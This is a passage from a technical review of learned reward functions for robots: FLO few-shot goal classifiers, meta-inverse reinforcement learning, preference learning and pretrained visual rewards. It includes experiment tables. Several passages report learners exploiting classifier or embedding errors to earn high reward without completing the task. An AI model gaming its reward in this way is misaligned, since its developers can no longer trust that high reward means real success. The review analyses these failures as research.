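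The robot learned each of the 30 test tasks with the cross-entropy method, the same sample-and-refine search that the planner uses. To measure the result, Xie and colleagues shifted the final rope and the goal rope to the same centre and computed the average distance between corresponding pearls. They also trained the robot with this measure as the reward, and they call that version the oracle because it uses the pearls' true positions, which a real robot would not know.

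| Reward | Median distance (lower is better) | Middle half of the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | 0.54 | 0.34 to 0.70 |
| Autoencoder distance | 0.59 | 0.50 to 0.69 |
| FLO | 0.27 | 0.18 to 0.34 |
| Oracle | 0.16 | 0.13 to 0.23 |

FLO closes about 70% of the gap between pixel distance and the oracle. With FLO, three quarters of the tasks ended at 0.34 or better, compared with only a quarter with pixel distance. Some of the remaining error doesn't come from the classifier, since the learning algorithm doesn't reach the exact shape even with the oracle's perfect reward (0.16).

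The pixel baseline is at an unfair disadvantage here because it rewards the robot for putting the rope in the same place as in one of the images, while the evaluation ignores the rope's position. Shifting both ropes to a common centre before computing the distance could have avoided this, and would have been easy against the simulator's fixed, clean background. Xie and colleagues call pixel distance a reasonably good metric in these conditions, which seems too favourable given their results, but they don't expect it to work with real images of new objects.

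In most of the runs that went badly, the learning algorithm had maximised the reward. The robot had exploited the classifier's errors by finding wrong rope shapes that the classifier scored highly.

The training data probably explains this, since few of its failed examples would be near misses for any particular shape. A classifier can learn to tell an S from a straight line without learning how bent an S may be. Reinforcement learning tests that boundary because it keeps trying variations and favours whichever the classifier scores highest. Xie and colleagues propose collecting such mistakes and retraining the classifier on them, as Fu and colleagues did for single tasks, but leave this to future work. They don't report how many runs failed in this way or how often the classifier was wrong on ordinary images, so we can't tell how much accuracy it lost under optimisation.

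### Navigating to an object

The last experiment took place in VizDoom, a research environment built on a first-person video game. An agent started in a room with several objects and had to go to one of them. The classifier had to learn which object was the target and how close the agent had to get. The meta-training images showed the target among four other objects, from 70 to 90 units away in success images and from 100 to 200 units away in failure images. Views of walls and corners also served as failure images, as did success images from other tasks.

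The agent could go forward, turn left, turn right or stand still, and it had 30 steps per attempt. The policy received the agent's location and direction as input, so only the reward depended on images. This made learning much easier than it would be for a robot that must also choose its actions from camera images. A person counted a trial as a success if the target was in the lower third of the agent's view at any moment.

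FLO succeeded in 35 of the 45 trials (77.8%), autoencoder distance in about 20 (44.0%) and pixel distance in about 15 (33.0%). The difference would be too large to be chance if the trials were independent, but they aren't fully independent, since they come from only nine tasks and a classifier that misidentifies one target could cause all five trials for it to fail. Some of the baselines' successes may also be luck, because passing through a suitable position counts as a success, and the test didn't include a randomly moving agent for comparison.

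VizDoom has few objects, so Xie and colleagues could not reserve any as new targets. The test tasks combined familiar targets with familiar distractors in new arrangements. FLO could therefore have learned a separate detector for each object during meta-training and used the five success images only to pick the right one. This is still useful, and neither baseline does it well, but it is less impressive than learning to recognise an object the network has never seen.

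The other two experiments are harder, but they also stay close to the training data. The objects on the table were new, but "to the left of" and the other directions were the kind of relation FLO was trained on. The rope shapes were also new, but they came from the same random procedure as the training shapes. The results support the claim that FLO can learn another task of a familiar kind from five images. They don't show whether it can learn a new kind of task, which later work examined separately.

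### What the comparisons leave out

FLO beat both distances in all three experiments, but it also used much more information. Its meta-training used success and failure labels for 100 to 360 tasks, while the autoencoder was trained on the images without the labels and pixel distance used no training data. The experiments therefore show that labelled data from other tasks helps a great deal, but not how much of the gain depends on meta-learning rather than on any reasonable use of the same labels.

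Separating the two would have required a classifier trained on the same data in the ordinary way, for instance by fine-tuning a network with the five success photographs as positives and all the meta-training photographs as negatives. This classifier would probably fail on the fork task. All five positives show the fork and the plate, and none of the negatives do, because the test objects are new. The network could fit its data perfectly by detecting a fork, and would then accept a fork on the left as readily as one on the right. Such a failure would have been strong evidence for meta-learning, but without the experiment it is only a prediction.

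The comparisons also lack a classifier built on strong pretrained features, although suitable networks existed in 2018. For real photographs, Xie and colleagues initialise FLO's first layer with weights from one of these, the large image classification network VGG-16, and train the other layers from scratch. A first layer detects little more than edges and patches of colour, so this gives almost no evidence of how much the deeper features could have helped. Today a frozen pretrained network is a normal starting point. In the assembly system PAKT, Johannsmeier and Narang use a frozen ResNet-10, but they train a separate classifier for each task instead of sharing one model across tasks.

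Ebert and colleagues don't compare the classifier with clicking on the goal position. They explain that clicking is a different form of task specification, so the two methods wouldn't start from the same information. That is a fair experimental design choice, but users might care more about this comparison than the ones reported. Someone who wants a fork moved has to choose between the two methods, and nobody measured which one succeeds more often. The planner also requires every target object to stay visible throughout, which rules out tasks such as putting something into a box and closing the lid, even if the classifier could recognise that the task was complete.

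### Later tests and successors

No independent group appears to have published a replication of the three experiments. The closest later work changed either the data the user provides or the role of meta-learning.

*Neural Task Success Classifiers for Robotic Manipulation from Few Real Demonstrations* (Mohtasib, Ghalamzan E. and colleagues, 2021) trained each classifier on five demonstrations of one task, without meta-learning. A person guided the hands of a Pepper robot through kitchen tasks, such as putting a ketchup bottle on a tray, and touched a sensor on the robot's head when the task was done. All camera frames before the touch were labelled as failures and those after it as successes. Five demonstrations produced about 1,100 to 1,700 labelled images.

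This weakens the claim that ordinary users can't be expected to supply examples of failure, since the demonstrations already contain them. But these examples only show a task on its way to success, and don't include mistakes such as a bottle that has fallen over next to the tray.

The tests used new backgrounds and unfamiliar distractor objects, the condition in which FLO performed worst. An ordinary convolutional network reached 82.4% accuracy on the kitchen tasks but missed nearly half of the successes. The best network reached 97.3%. It also learned to estimate task progress, and it used domain adaptation, which makes the features of the demonstrations and of the new conditions more similar. Going from five demonstrations to ten improved the results only slightly.

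Mohtasib and colleagues also tested a type of baseline missing from FLO's experiments, a classifier that uses features from NASNet, a network pretrained on ImageNet photos. It scored only 61.9% on the kitchen tasks, while answering "not finished" every time would score about 65% on those test sets. On a second dataset, recorded with another robot, the same design reached 88.1%, close to the ordinary network's 90.3%. The poor kitchen result may be due more to the six newly trained layers on top of NASNet than to the pretrained features, so it isn't evidence that such features generally work poorly. Still, adding them to FLO's comparison wouldn't necessarily have produced a stronger baseline.

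Their objection to meta-learning is that it needs a very large number of training examples. This is hard to defend on image counts, since their five kitchen tasks use 7,253 training frames, more than FLO's 5,490 photographs for 122 tasks. The frames take much less effort to collect and label, though, because the robot records ten per second and one touch labels a whole demonstration. Their study measures only classification, and no robot learned or planned with these classifiers. The 97.3% is therefore not comparable with FLO's success rates, and the study does not test whether the classifiers stay accurate when a policy exploits them.

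*MT-Opt* (2021), a larger-scale system for learning many robot skills together, relied on labels instead. It trained one success detector for all its tasks and used an identification number to tell it which task to judge. Each task took about 5,000 labelled images, nearly as many as FLO used for all of its tasks in the object experiment. People kept labelling images from situations where the detector had been wrong, and retrained it on them. This directly addresses the kind of errors that were exploited in the rope experiment, but a number can't specify a task the detector hasn't been trained on, so every new task again needs its own labels.

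*MURAL* (2021) also uses meta-learning, but to help a success classifier account for its uncertainty when it assigns rewards. It trains the classifier on success examples for the task and on states that the robot's current policy visits, which it treats as failures. These failures come from the task itself and change with the policy, whereas those in FLO come from other tasks and stay fixed after meta-training.

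*Generalize and Guide* (2026), which learns rewards from a few demonstrations, describes its method as an extension of FLO and of DVD, a 2021 classifier that detects success from video across several tasks. It also says that Xie and colleagues did not learn a reward function. That depends partly on how "reward function" is defined, since FLO's score served as the reward in two of the three experiments but gives no credit for partial progress.

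## Meta-learned reward functions from demonstrations and preferences

FLO's thresholded reward gives a reinforcement learner no guidance before it first succeeds. Some tasks also have no finished state to photograph. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) gives the example of driving, where safety and comfort along the way matter as well as the destination. Methods that meta-learn a reward function from demonstrations or preferences try to solve both problems.

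### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning takes recordings of an expert and looks for a reward function that would explain them. Most of the meta-learning methods build on its maximum entropy version, which assumes that the expert follows a trajectory $\tau$ (a sequence of states and actions) with probability

$$p(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\big(R(\tau)\big),$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the total reward along the trajectory and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If three possible routes have total rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the expert takes them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. Learning means finding the reward function that makes the recorded demonstrations most probable. In each round, the algorithm works out how a robot would behave under the current reward function. It then raises the reward of states that the expert visits more often than this robot, and lowers the reward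 of states that the robot visits more often. The lowering does the job of failure examples, which FLO has to take from other tasks.

A single demonstration usually fits many reward functions. If the expert moves a fork around the left side of a cup, the reward could be for the fork's final position, for staying away from the cup, or for going left. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning needs many demonstrations to tell these apart. Meta-learning is meant to narrow the choice by using demonstrations of related tasks.

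### Learning an initial reward function

Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply MAML to this problem. The adaptation step uses a few demonstrations of a task, and the outer objective tests the adapted reward function on other demonstrations of that task:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}^{\text{test}}_{\mathcal{T}_i}\big(\theta - \alpha\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}^{\text{tr}}_{\mathcal{T}_i}(\theta)\big),$$

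where $\mathcal{L}$ is the negative log-probability of the demonstrations. The structure is the same as FLO's, but neither loss needs labelled failures. Instead, the algorithm has to compute the best policy for the current reward function again and again, which is practical only if the environment has a manageable number of states and known rules.

In the main experiment, an agent in simulated houses had to go to an object or carry one from one place to another. There were 1,004 meta-training tasks, and each new task came with five demonstrations. The reward function received first-person images in which every pixel was labelled with the correct object class, so it did not have to learn to recognise objects. The table shows how often the best policy under the learned reward completed the task.

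| Reward function | Navigation, familiar houses | Pick and place, familiar houses | Navigation, new houses | Pick and place, new houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining, then fine-tuning | 83.7% | 37.3% | 89.7% | 38.3% |
| Trained from scratch | 87.9% | 42.4% | 89.9% | 48.1% |
| Meta-learned | 90.7% | 52.3% | 91.0% | 56.3% |

Meta-learning helps mainly on the harder tasks, where it improves on training from scratch by eight to ten percentage points. Ordinary pretraining gives worse results than training from scratch. The pretrained and meta-learned reward functions use the same earlier tasks, which makes this the comparison that FLO's experiments lacked.

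Xu and colleagues also report overall success rates in familiar houses of 77.3% for meta-learning and 65.4% for training from scratch, but the 77.3% is inconsistent with their results for the separate task types. Judging by the other rows, about half of these tasks were pick-and-place, which would put the meta-learned reward at about 72%. Meta-learning does better in every column, but its advantage is probably smaller than the overall figures suggest.

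A second experiment used top-down images of a small game world. The agent had to reach one object, avoid two others and prefer dirt to grass. The demonstrations came from one arrangement of the objects and the test used another, so a reward function that had memorised the demonstrated path would fail. The meta-learned reward worked with fewer than ten demonstrations, whereas the alternatives overfitted. With 20 or more, training from scratch did equally well.

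### Inferring a task variable

Context-based methods compute a task variable, a short list of numbers that summarises the demonstration, and give it to the reward function as an extra input. The reward function's parameters stay the same for each new task. For tasks that differ only in where an object should go, the variable might encode the goal position.

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, introduce a method called PEMIRL, which learns from a mixed pile of demonstrations without labels for which task each belongs to. One network, $q_\psi(m\mid\tau)$, infers the task variable $m$ from a demonstration, and another, $f_\theta(s,a,m)$, gives the reward. Their training objective is

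$$\min_{\theta,\psi}\; \mathbb{E}_{m}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_E(\tau\mid m)\,\|\,p_\theta(\tau\mid m)\big)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{m,\,\tau\sim p_\theta(\tau\mid m)}\big[\log q_\psi(m\mid\tau)\big].$$

The first term measures how far behaviour under the learned reward, $p_\theta$, differs from the expert's behaviour, $p_E$. The second term favours rewards that produce behaviour from which one can infer the task variable $m$. Without the second term, the reward function could ignore $m$ and learn an average over all tasks.

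The most informative test checks whether the reward captures the goal or only the demonstrated movements. A simulated point has to get around a barrier to reach a target. Yu and colleagues provided one demonstration with a new target, then moved the barrier to the other side so the demonstrated route no longer worked. Policies that imitated the demonstration scored about −29 (higher is better). A policy trained from scratch on the reward PEMIRL inferred scored −9.0, close to the expert's −5.4. In a similar test with a four-legged robot that had lost the use of two legs, the new policy scored 153, the expert scored 331, and the imitators scored below zero.

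Inferring a reward brought no clear benefit if nothing changed after the demonstration. In the ordinary maze, PEMIRL scored −7.4, while plain imitation from one demonstration scored −6.7. The reward is useful when the robot must reach the same goal in different circumstances, though it must then practise again.

Ghasemipour, Gu and Zemel (2019), in *SMILe*, train a discriminator $D(s,a,C)$ to distinguish the expert's states and actions from the robot's, given some demonstrations $C$ of the task. The robot's reward is $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which is high wherever its behaviour looks like the expert's. Leaving aside differences between environments, the objective is

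$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{C}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\rho_\pi(s,a\mid C)\,\|\,\rho_E(s,a\mid C)\big)\Big],$$

where $\rho_\pi$ and $\rho_E$ describe how often the robot and the expert visit each state and take each action.

In the main SMILe experiment, a simulated two-legged runner had to match the speed shown in one to four demonstrations. With four demonstrations for each training task, SMILe missed the target speed by 0.18 on average, while meta-learned imitation, which copies the expert's actions directly, missed it by 0.93. Imitation is a weak baseline here, because the targets ranged from 0.05 to 2.95 and a runner that always went at 1.5 would have missed by 0.75 on average. SMILe did almost as well (0.19) when it used the expert's states without the actions. This matters for robots that learn from video, where the actions are usually unknown.

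SMILe is better at producing policies than reusable rewards. Once the robot behaves exactly like the expert, an ideal discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere and the reward is zero everywhere. Yu and colleagues saw this problem in a related method, whose discriminator gave no useful reward after they moved the barrier. The design is still attractive for goal classifiers because the context $C$ can take other forms. Ghasemipour and colleagues mention instructions and images of a desired goal, although they tested only demonstrations. *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adopts the context-based approach partly because it can reuse stored data.

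### Adapting a reward from comparisons

A demonstration requires someone who can do the task with the robot's body. In preference learning, the user only watches two short clips of the robot and chooses the better one. The standard model turns a reward function $\hat r$ into a prediction of that choice:

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{\exp\sum_t \hat r(s_t^1,a_t^1)}{\exp\sum_t \hat r(s_t^1,a_t^1) + \exp\sum_t \hat r(s_t^2,a_t^2)},$$

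where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the two clips. If their total rewards are 2 and 1, the model predicts that the user will choose the first clip 73% of the time. Training adjusts $\hat r$ until these predictions match the user's answers.

Hejna and Sadigh use MAML to pretrain the reward model $\hat r$ on comparisons from earlier tasks. As the robot practises a new task, it periodically asks the user to compare clips on which several copies of the reward model disagree. After each round of answers, the system resets the model to its meta-learned weights and adapts it to all the answers so far. Continuing from the previous weights worked less well, probably because early answers concern clumsy behaviour that the robot no longer shows.

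The method was pretrained on ten tasks from Meta-World, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and tested on six new ones. It used a twentieth as many comparisons as PEBBLE, an earlier method without pretraining, and matched a robot trained with the true reward on every task except pressing a button. On three tasks, halving the method's comparisons gave nearly the same result.

PEBBLE needed 25,000 comparisons to learn to open a drawer, so a twentyfold reduction would still leave 1,250, which is far more to ask of a user than five photographs. Pretraining also used 6,000 comparisons for each of 25 variations of each of the ten tasks, or 1.5 million in total. A program generated these answers from known reward functions, which is easy in a simulator, but a person could not answer that many.

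The tests with human answers were smaller. Four users each gave 48 answers to teach a simulated arm to reach a point, and the pretrained model did better than PEBBLE for all four. Performance declined once a user's answers agreed with the true reward less than 75% of the time. Users could skip comparisons, since some were hard to answer because the clips looked almost identical. All the users knew the field, so it is unclear how well the method would work for FLO's intended users.

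On a real Franka arm, the method came closer to the goal than PEBBLE in all four tests, but its average distance never met Hejna and Sadigh's definition of success. The averages were 6.1 and 5.6 cm for reaching, against a limit of 2.5 cm, and 18.8 and 5.6 cm for pushing a block, against a limit of 5 cm. Some of the gap may come from moving the policy from simulation to the real arm.

Hejna and Sadigh also compared a method that learns from 200 preference comparisons with one that learns from 200 examples of successful states. The example-based method took longer to learn to run at a target speed and did it less well, even when its examples came from an expert. It failed in a maze with a barrier and a reward only at the goal, where the preference-based method nearly matched training on the true reward.

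These results are weaker evidence for richer input than they seem. The preference method had pretrained on ten related tasks, while the example-based method had no such data. In the maze, the program that answered the comparisons also used a reward for approaching the gap beside the barrier, so its answers included information about the route to the goal. Comparing the preference method with FLO, pretrained on the same tasks, would have been fairer.

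### Learning from behaviour with known rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning can infer the wrong goal if the demonstrator makes mistakes that its model of behaviour doesn't allow for. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, avoid modelling the demonstrator. They assume a dataset of earlier tasks for which both the behaviour and the true rewards are known, and treat the whole problem as regression. One network $f$ condenses $N$ recordings of behaviour into a task encoding, and a second network $g$ uses it to predict the reward of any state $s$:

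$$\min_{f,g}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(g(s, f(\tau_1,\dots,\tau_N)) - R(s)\big)^2\Big].$$

The recordings can show clumsy attempts or even gestures, as long as people communicate their goals in the same way during training and use. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions and with enough data, no other method can do better on average than theirs from the same behaviour. On an earlier benchmark with imperfect demonstrators, their method came close to the best possible score. On Meta-World's reaching and pick-and-place tasks, it inferred rewards about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed. It needed more data for pick-and-place, which the robot could learn only from an exceptionally accurate reward.

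FLO fits the same formula. If the recordings are five success photographs and $R(s)$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, then $g$ predicts the probability of success and is a goal classifier that takes its examples as context. If full rewards replace these labels, the learned function can also guide the robot before it succeeds. But somebody then has to supply numerical rewards for many states of every training task, which is much harder for photographs of a table than for a simulator.

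### Concentrating on one target task

Fast adaptation is useful when many new tasks are expected. *Generalize and Guide* (July 2026) instead aims to learn a single target task as well as possible from a few demonstrations. Its method, MPG, uses recordings from related tasks, but the robot practises only on the target task. Meta-inverse reinforcement learning usually requires practice in the environments of all the training tasks, which is a serious obstacle outside a simulator.

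MPG's reward has two parts:

$$\tilde R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) = d(s_t,a_t) + \lambda\,\big[p(s_t) - p(s_{t+1})\big].$$

The discriminator $d$ estimates whether a state and action belong to expert behaviour for the demonstrated task. Like DVD, it learns from pairs of recordings of the same task or different tasks, but it also treats the robot's own attempts as negative examples during training. The function $p$ estimates how many steps separate a state from the nearest expert state, so the second part of the reward encourages the robot to move back towards expert states. If $p$ is fixed and rewards aren't discounted, this part adds up to the difference between the starting and final distances, so the robot can't gain extra reward by moving back and forth.

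On nine simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, MPG averaged 81.2% success, 24.7 percentage points more than the average from taking the best of nine baselines on each task. The best single baseline, an imitation method that also used the other tasks, averaged 40.7%. PEMIRL averaged 11.0%, which *Generalize and Guide* attributes to meta-training using up some of a fixed amount of practice. This is good evidence against meta-training for one task, but someone with a hundred new tasks could meta-train once for all of them. MPG's lead also varies by task, and on locking a door, the confidence intervals for its 57.6% and the best baseline's 52.0% overlap widely.

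Four related tasks were enough for block stacking, and adding four more did not improve results further. With 200 demonstrations of the target task, MPG averaged 85% on five tasks, while three standard methods averaged 70%, so MPG loses much of its advantage when demonstrations are plentiful.

*Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun et al., 2026) also starts from as few as five demonstrations but uses no meta-training. The system tracks points on the relevant objects, and a language model writes a short program that measures progress from how these points move. An optimiser then sets the program's numerical values. The same learned reward worked on a real robot arm after changes in object, position and camera view. The method's prior knowledge comes from general pretrained models, whereas ReWiND, a vision-language reward model, needs demonstrations of about 20 tasks in the target environment.

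### What each kind of input adds

A demonstration ends with a success example, so it gives at least as much information as one photograph of the outcome. The earlier frames show how to get there, which helps most when a robot is unlikely to succeed by chance, such as when it must grasp a block before stacking it. But those frames can also make the reward favor one way of doing the task. If every demonstration moves the fork around the left of the cup, the robot may learn that going left is part of the task. Five photographs of the outcome can't cause this mistake because they don't show the fork's path.

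Yu and colleagues' experiment with a moved barrier shows that meta-learning can separate the goal from the path. However, their maze tasks differed only in the target's position, so the task variable had little else to encode. If the training tasks had also differed in the route the user wanted, the same demonstration would have been ambiguous again.

A preference carries much less information than a photograph or a demonstration. One answer can at best halve the number of possible rewards, so picking one out of a thousand takes at least ten answers. But an answer can identify something undesirable, whereas success photographs never include a rejected alternative. For example, a user who prefers a clip with the fork on the right to one with the fork on the left has ruled out the goal "fork near the plate", as long as the clips are otherwise alike. The user also has to be available while the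 robot trains. In one of Hejna and Sadigh's tests, an expert user needed about an hour to answer the questions for closing a door, although this covered four training runs at once.

A goal classifier indicates when a task is finished, but a reward inferred from demonstrations or preferences can rank attempts without establishing what score counts as finished. Adding 1 to the reward of every step changes the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the predicted preference stays the same. The constant also cancels in maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning if all trajectories have the same length. A robot that has to arrange three objects in sequence would still need a success classifier, or some other signal, to decide when to move on to the next object.

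## Pretrained visual features instead of meta-learning

Pretrained visual features could remove the need for the thousands of labelled photographs of earlier tasks that FLO uses. A pretrained network turns an image into a list of numbers (its features), called an embedding, and similar scenes should have similar embeddings. If the embeddings are good enough, a classifier for a new goal only has to check whether an image's embedding is close to those of the user's success examples.

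The main argument for pretrained features is the breadth of their training data. FLO's object experiment covered pairs of objects on one table. In *R3M*, Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022) trained a network on Ego4D, more than 3,500 hours of video in which people in over 70 places cook, assemble things and socialise. No robotics laboratory could label a comparable range of tasks. The approach also fits Dahia and Pamplona Segundo's suggestion that good features may matter more than the method that uses them. Even Xie and colleagues took FLO's first layer, but no deeper layers, from the pretrained network VGG-16.

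### Comparing an image with the average success

Let $\phi(\mathbf{o})$ be the embedding of an image $\mathbf{o}$. The simplest classifier averages the embeddings of the $K$ success examples and accepts a new image if its distance to the average is at most a threshold $\tau$:

$$\mathbf{c} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\phi(\mathbf{o}_k), \qquad \text{accept } \mathbf{o} \text{ if } \|\phi(\mathbf{o}) - \mathbf{c}\| \le \tau.$$

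The average is the same prototype that Cao, Brbić and Leskovec (2020) define for prototypical networks in *Concept Learners for Few-Shot Learning*, except that those networks meta-train $\phi$ and here it stays frozen. Adding a task requires running the network once on each of five photographs. In *Learning from Few Examples*, a survey of few-shot methods, Parnami and Lee (2022) list fast inference and easy deployment among the advantages of comparing distances, and note that running an optimisation for each new task is undesirable in practice.

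An example with made-up numbers shows how much depends on the embedding. Suppose that it has 100 features, that each varies among successes with a standard deviation of 1, and that a fork on the wrong side of the plate shifts one of them by 5. For a new success, the squared distance to the average of $K$ examples is typically

$$100\,\Big(1 + \frac{1}{K}\Big),$$

or 200 with one example and 120 with five. The misplaced fork adds 25. But with five examples, the squared distance also varies by 17 to 20 from one image to the next, so if the features are normally distributed, even the best threshold misjudges about a quarter of the images. If the embedding had only four features, including the one for the fork, the typical values would be 4.8 for a success and 29.8 for a failure, and the best threshold would misjudge about 4%.

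More photographs hardly help, since even an unlimited number would only lower the 120 to 100. The problem is that the distance weights all 100 features equally. We can't tell from the success examples which feature matters, because here all the features vary equally among successes.

Success examples let a user estimate how many real successes a distance threshold would reject, but not how many failures it would accept, however many examples there are. Among six successes, each is equally likely to be the one farthest from the average of the other five, so a threshold at that largest distance would reject roughly one new success in six. But a failure, such as a fork on the left of the plate, may lie farther from the average than any success or closer than most of them.

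So $\tau$, like FLO's threshold, has to come from other tasks with known labels, or from failures such as the robot's early unsuccessful attempts. Other tasks can be a poor guide, since a distance of 10 may be small in a task where the whole scene changes between photographs but large in one where only a peg moves. Still, because $\tau$ is a single number, a few dozen labelled images may be enough to choose it, far fewer than FLO's meta-training needs.

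### DVD and human videos

Chen, Nair and Finn (2021), in *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos*, keep the frozen features but replace the fixed distance with a learned comparison. Their system, DVD, takes two videos and estimates the probability that they show the same task:

$$R(d_i, d_j) = f_{\text{sim}}\big(f_{\text{enc}}(d_i),\, f_{\text{enc}}(d_j)\big).$$

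The encoder $f_{\text{enc}}$ is a video network pretrained on Something-Something V2, which has 220,837 clips of people performing 174 basic actions. It stays fixed while a small network, $f_{\text{sim}}$, learns to tell whether videos show the same task. Each training set has three videos. Two show the same task, and the third is a negative example from a different task, as in FLO. About half of the videos in each training batch show a robot, so $f_{\text{sim}}$ has to match a hand closing a drawer with a gripper closing one.

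A user specifies a new task with one video of a person doing it. DVD scores how similar the predicted video for each candidate action sequence is to the person's video, and the planner executes the sequence with the highest score.

Chen and colleagues tested this in simulation on closing a drawer, turning a faucet and pushing a cup, after training $f_{\text{sim}}$ on other tasks. With only robot videos of three tasks as training data, the planner succeeded in 32.7% of trials, compared with 20.4% for random movements. It closed the drawer 67% of the time but turned the faucet only 1% of the time, and the researchers suspect that it moved to the same area whatever the user's video showed. Adding human videos of nine actions raised the average to 55.1%, but with twelve actions it fell to 46.0%.

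They also tried DVD on a real arm in an unfamiliar setting. The version with six human actions succeeded in 13 of 20 trials on a familiar task and 14 of 20 on a new one, whereas the versions without human videos managed at most 5 and 8. The versions with nine or twelve human actions succeeded in 9 to 11 trials. Human videos clearly help, but 13 and 14 are the best results from several versions, so a new user should probably expect slightly fewer successes.

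The test tasks were new to $f_{\text{sim}}$ but apparently not to the encoder, whose pretraining had covered all 174 actions in the collection. DVD therefore shows that a comparison can transfer to a task that the features already cover. Chen and colleagues also say that they tested only coarse movements, not fine manipulation.

### Features for policies and features for rewards

Nair and colleagues designed R3M as the frozen visual input for policies that imitate demonstrations. It is trained to give video frames that are close in time more similar embeddings than frames that are far apart, and to link the embeddings to the written description of each clip. A penalty favours embeddings in which most features are near zero. With R3M and 20 demonstrations per task, a real robot arm learned tasks such as putting lettuce in a pan and folding a towel. It succeeded more than half the time on average,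 nearly twice as often as with features from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions.

It would be natural to expect that features this useful to a policy also make good rewards. Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, found that they often don't. Their own representation, VIP, has the same architecture, training data and hyperparameters as R3M but a different training objective. It treats the last frame of each clip as a goal and trains the embedding so that the distance from any earlier frame to this goal reflects how many steps remain. The robot's reward for a step is the amount by which it reduces the distance to a goal image $\mathbf{g}$:

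$$R(\mathbf{o}_t, \mathbf{o}_{t+1}) = \|\phi(\mathbf{o}_t) - \phi(\mathbf{g})\| - \|\phi(\mathbf{o}_{t+1}) - \phi(\mathbf{g})\|.$$

Unlike FLO's thresholded score, this guides the robot from its first movement. It needs a threshold only if the robot must detect when it has finished.

Ma and colleagues tested the reward on 12 tasks in a simulated kitchen, seen from three camera positions. With VIP, a planner solved about 30% of the tasks when it compared 32 action sequences at a time, and up to 44% when it compared more. With the other representations, including R3M, comparing more sequences often made the results worse, because the planner found images that were close to the goal in the embedding but no closer to finishing the task.

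VIP also works less well on some tasks. For 4 of the 12, its reward did not correlate highly with a hand-written reward at any of the three camera positions.

They also used the rewards to help a real robot arm learn from about 20 demonstrations per task. Plain imitation copies every recorded movement equally, whereas reward-weighted imitation gives more weight to those with a high reward. The table shows success rates over ten runs.

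| Features and method | Close drawer | Push bottle | Place melon | Fold towel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R3M, plain imitation | 10% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| R3M, weighted by R3M reward | 80% | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| VIP, plain imitation | 50% | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| VIP, weighted by VIP reward | 100% | 90% | 60% | 90% |

Each entry is based on only ten runs, but VIP's reward has a large effect on all four tasks, and R3M's reward helps on the two easier ones. When Ma and colleagues trained VIP on the 20 demonstrations instead of the human videos, it failed every time.

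However, this experiment is an easy test of the reward. The recordings were demonstrations of the task, so the reward only had to pick out the important moments, such as gripping the edge of the towel. It never had to do a goal classifier's job of distinguishing a properly folded towel from a badly folded one.

The comparison between the two representations is more informative because both use a ResNet-50, a standard image network, and both learned from Ego4D. The difference in their rewards therefore comes from how training shaped the distances between embeddings. An embedding can contain all the information a policy needs and still place a failure close to a success.

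### RoboCLIP and a single demonstration

Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *RoboCLIP*, took the idea of a simple comparison to its limit by training nothing except the policy. They used S3D, a video network pretrained on clips of everyday activities together with descriptions of them. S3D embeds the robot's whole attempt as $\mathbf{z}^v$ and the user's specification as $\mathbf{z}^d$, which can be one demonstration video or a phrase such as "robot closing green drawer". The reward is zero until the end of the attempt, and then

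$$r = \mathbf{z}^d \cdot \mathbf{z}^v.$$

On simulated tasks, RoboCLIP worked two to three times as well as two inverse reinforcement learning methods given the same single demonstration. Those methods are a weak baseline because they normally need many demonstrations, but they had access to the simulator's exact state, while RoboCLIP's reward used only video.

A reward based on similarity between whole videos can teach a robot the style of a demonstration along with its goal. In one demonstration, the arm twirled its wrist while opening a hinged cabinet. The trained robot twirled its wrist too, but missed the handle and pushed the door open near the hinge.

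RoboCLIP also provides a direct test of averaging. With a dot product, comparing an attempt with the average of several demonstrations gives the same result as averaging the separate similarities:

$$\mathbf{z}^v \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{z}^d_k = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{z}^v \cdot \mathbf{z}^d_k.$$

Sontakke and colleagues found that several demonstrations produced a worse reward than a single demonstration. Their explanation is that a blend of several embeddings may not match the embedding of any successful attempt. This is a problem for the distance-to-average classifier, though perhaps less so when the examples are photographs of an outcome, since these don't differ in the route the arm took.

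They also replaced S3D with CLIP and compared the last image of each attempt with the written instruction. This gave no useful signal. They suggest that CLIP's features identify the objects in a picture but contain no information about motion or task completion. Because the test compared images with text, it doesn't show how well CLIP would work with photographs of successful attempts.

This method also lacks a threshold, so the similarity score doesn't show when the task is done or when the policy is good enough. Sontakke and colleagues trained for a fixed number of steps and then used the simulator's true reward to choose the best policy. They acknowledge that outside a simulator, a person would have to make that choice. On harder tasks, such as pushing a coffee cup, the robot sometimes approached the object without finishing, and the researchers had to fine-tune the policy on a demonstration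 that included the actions.

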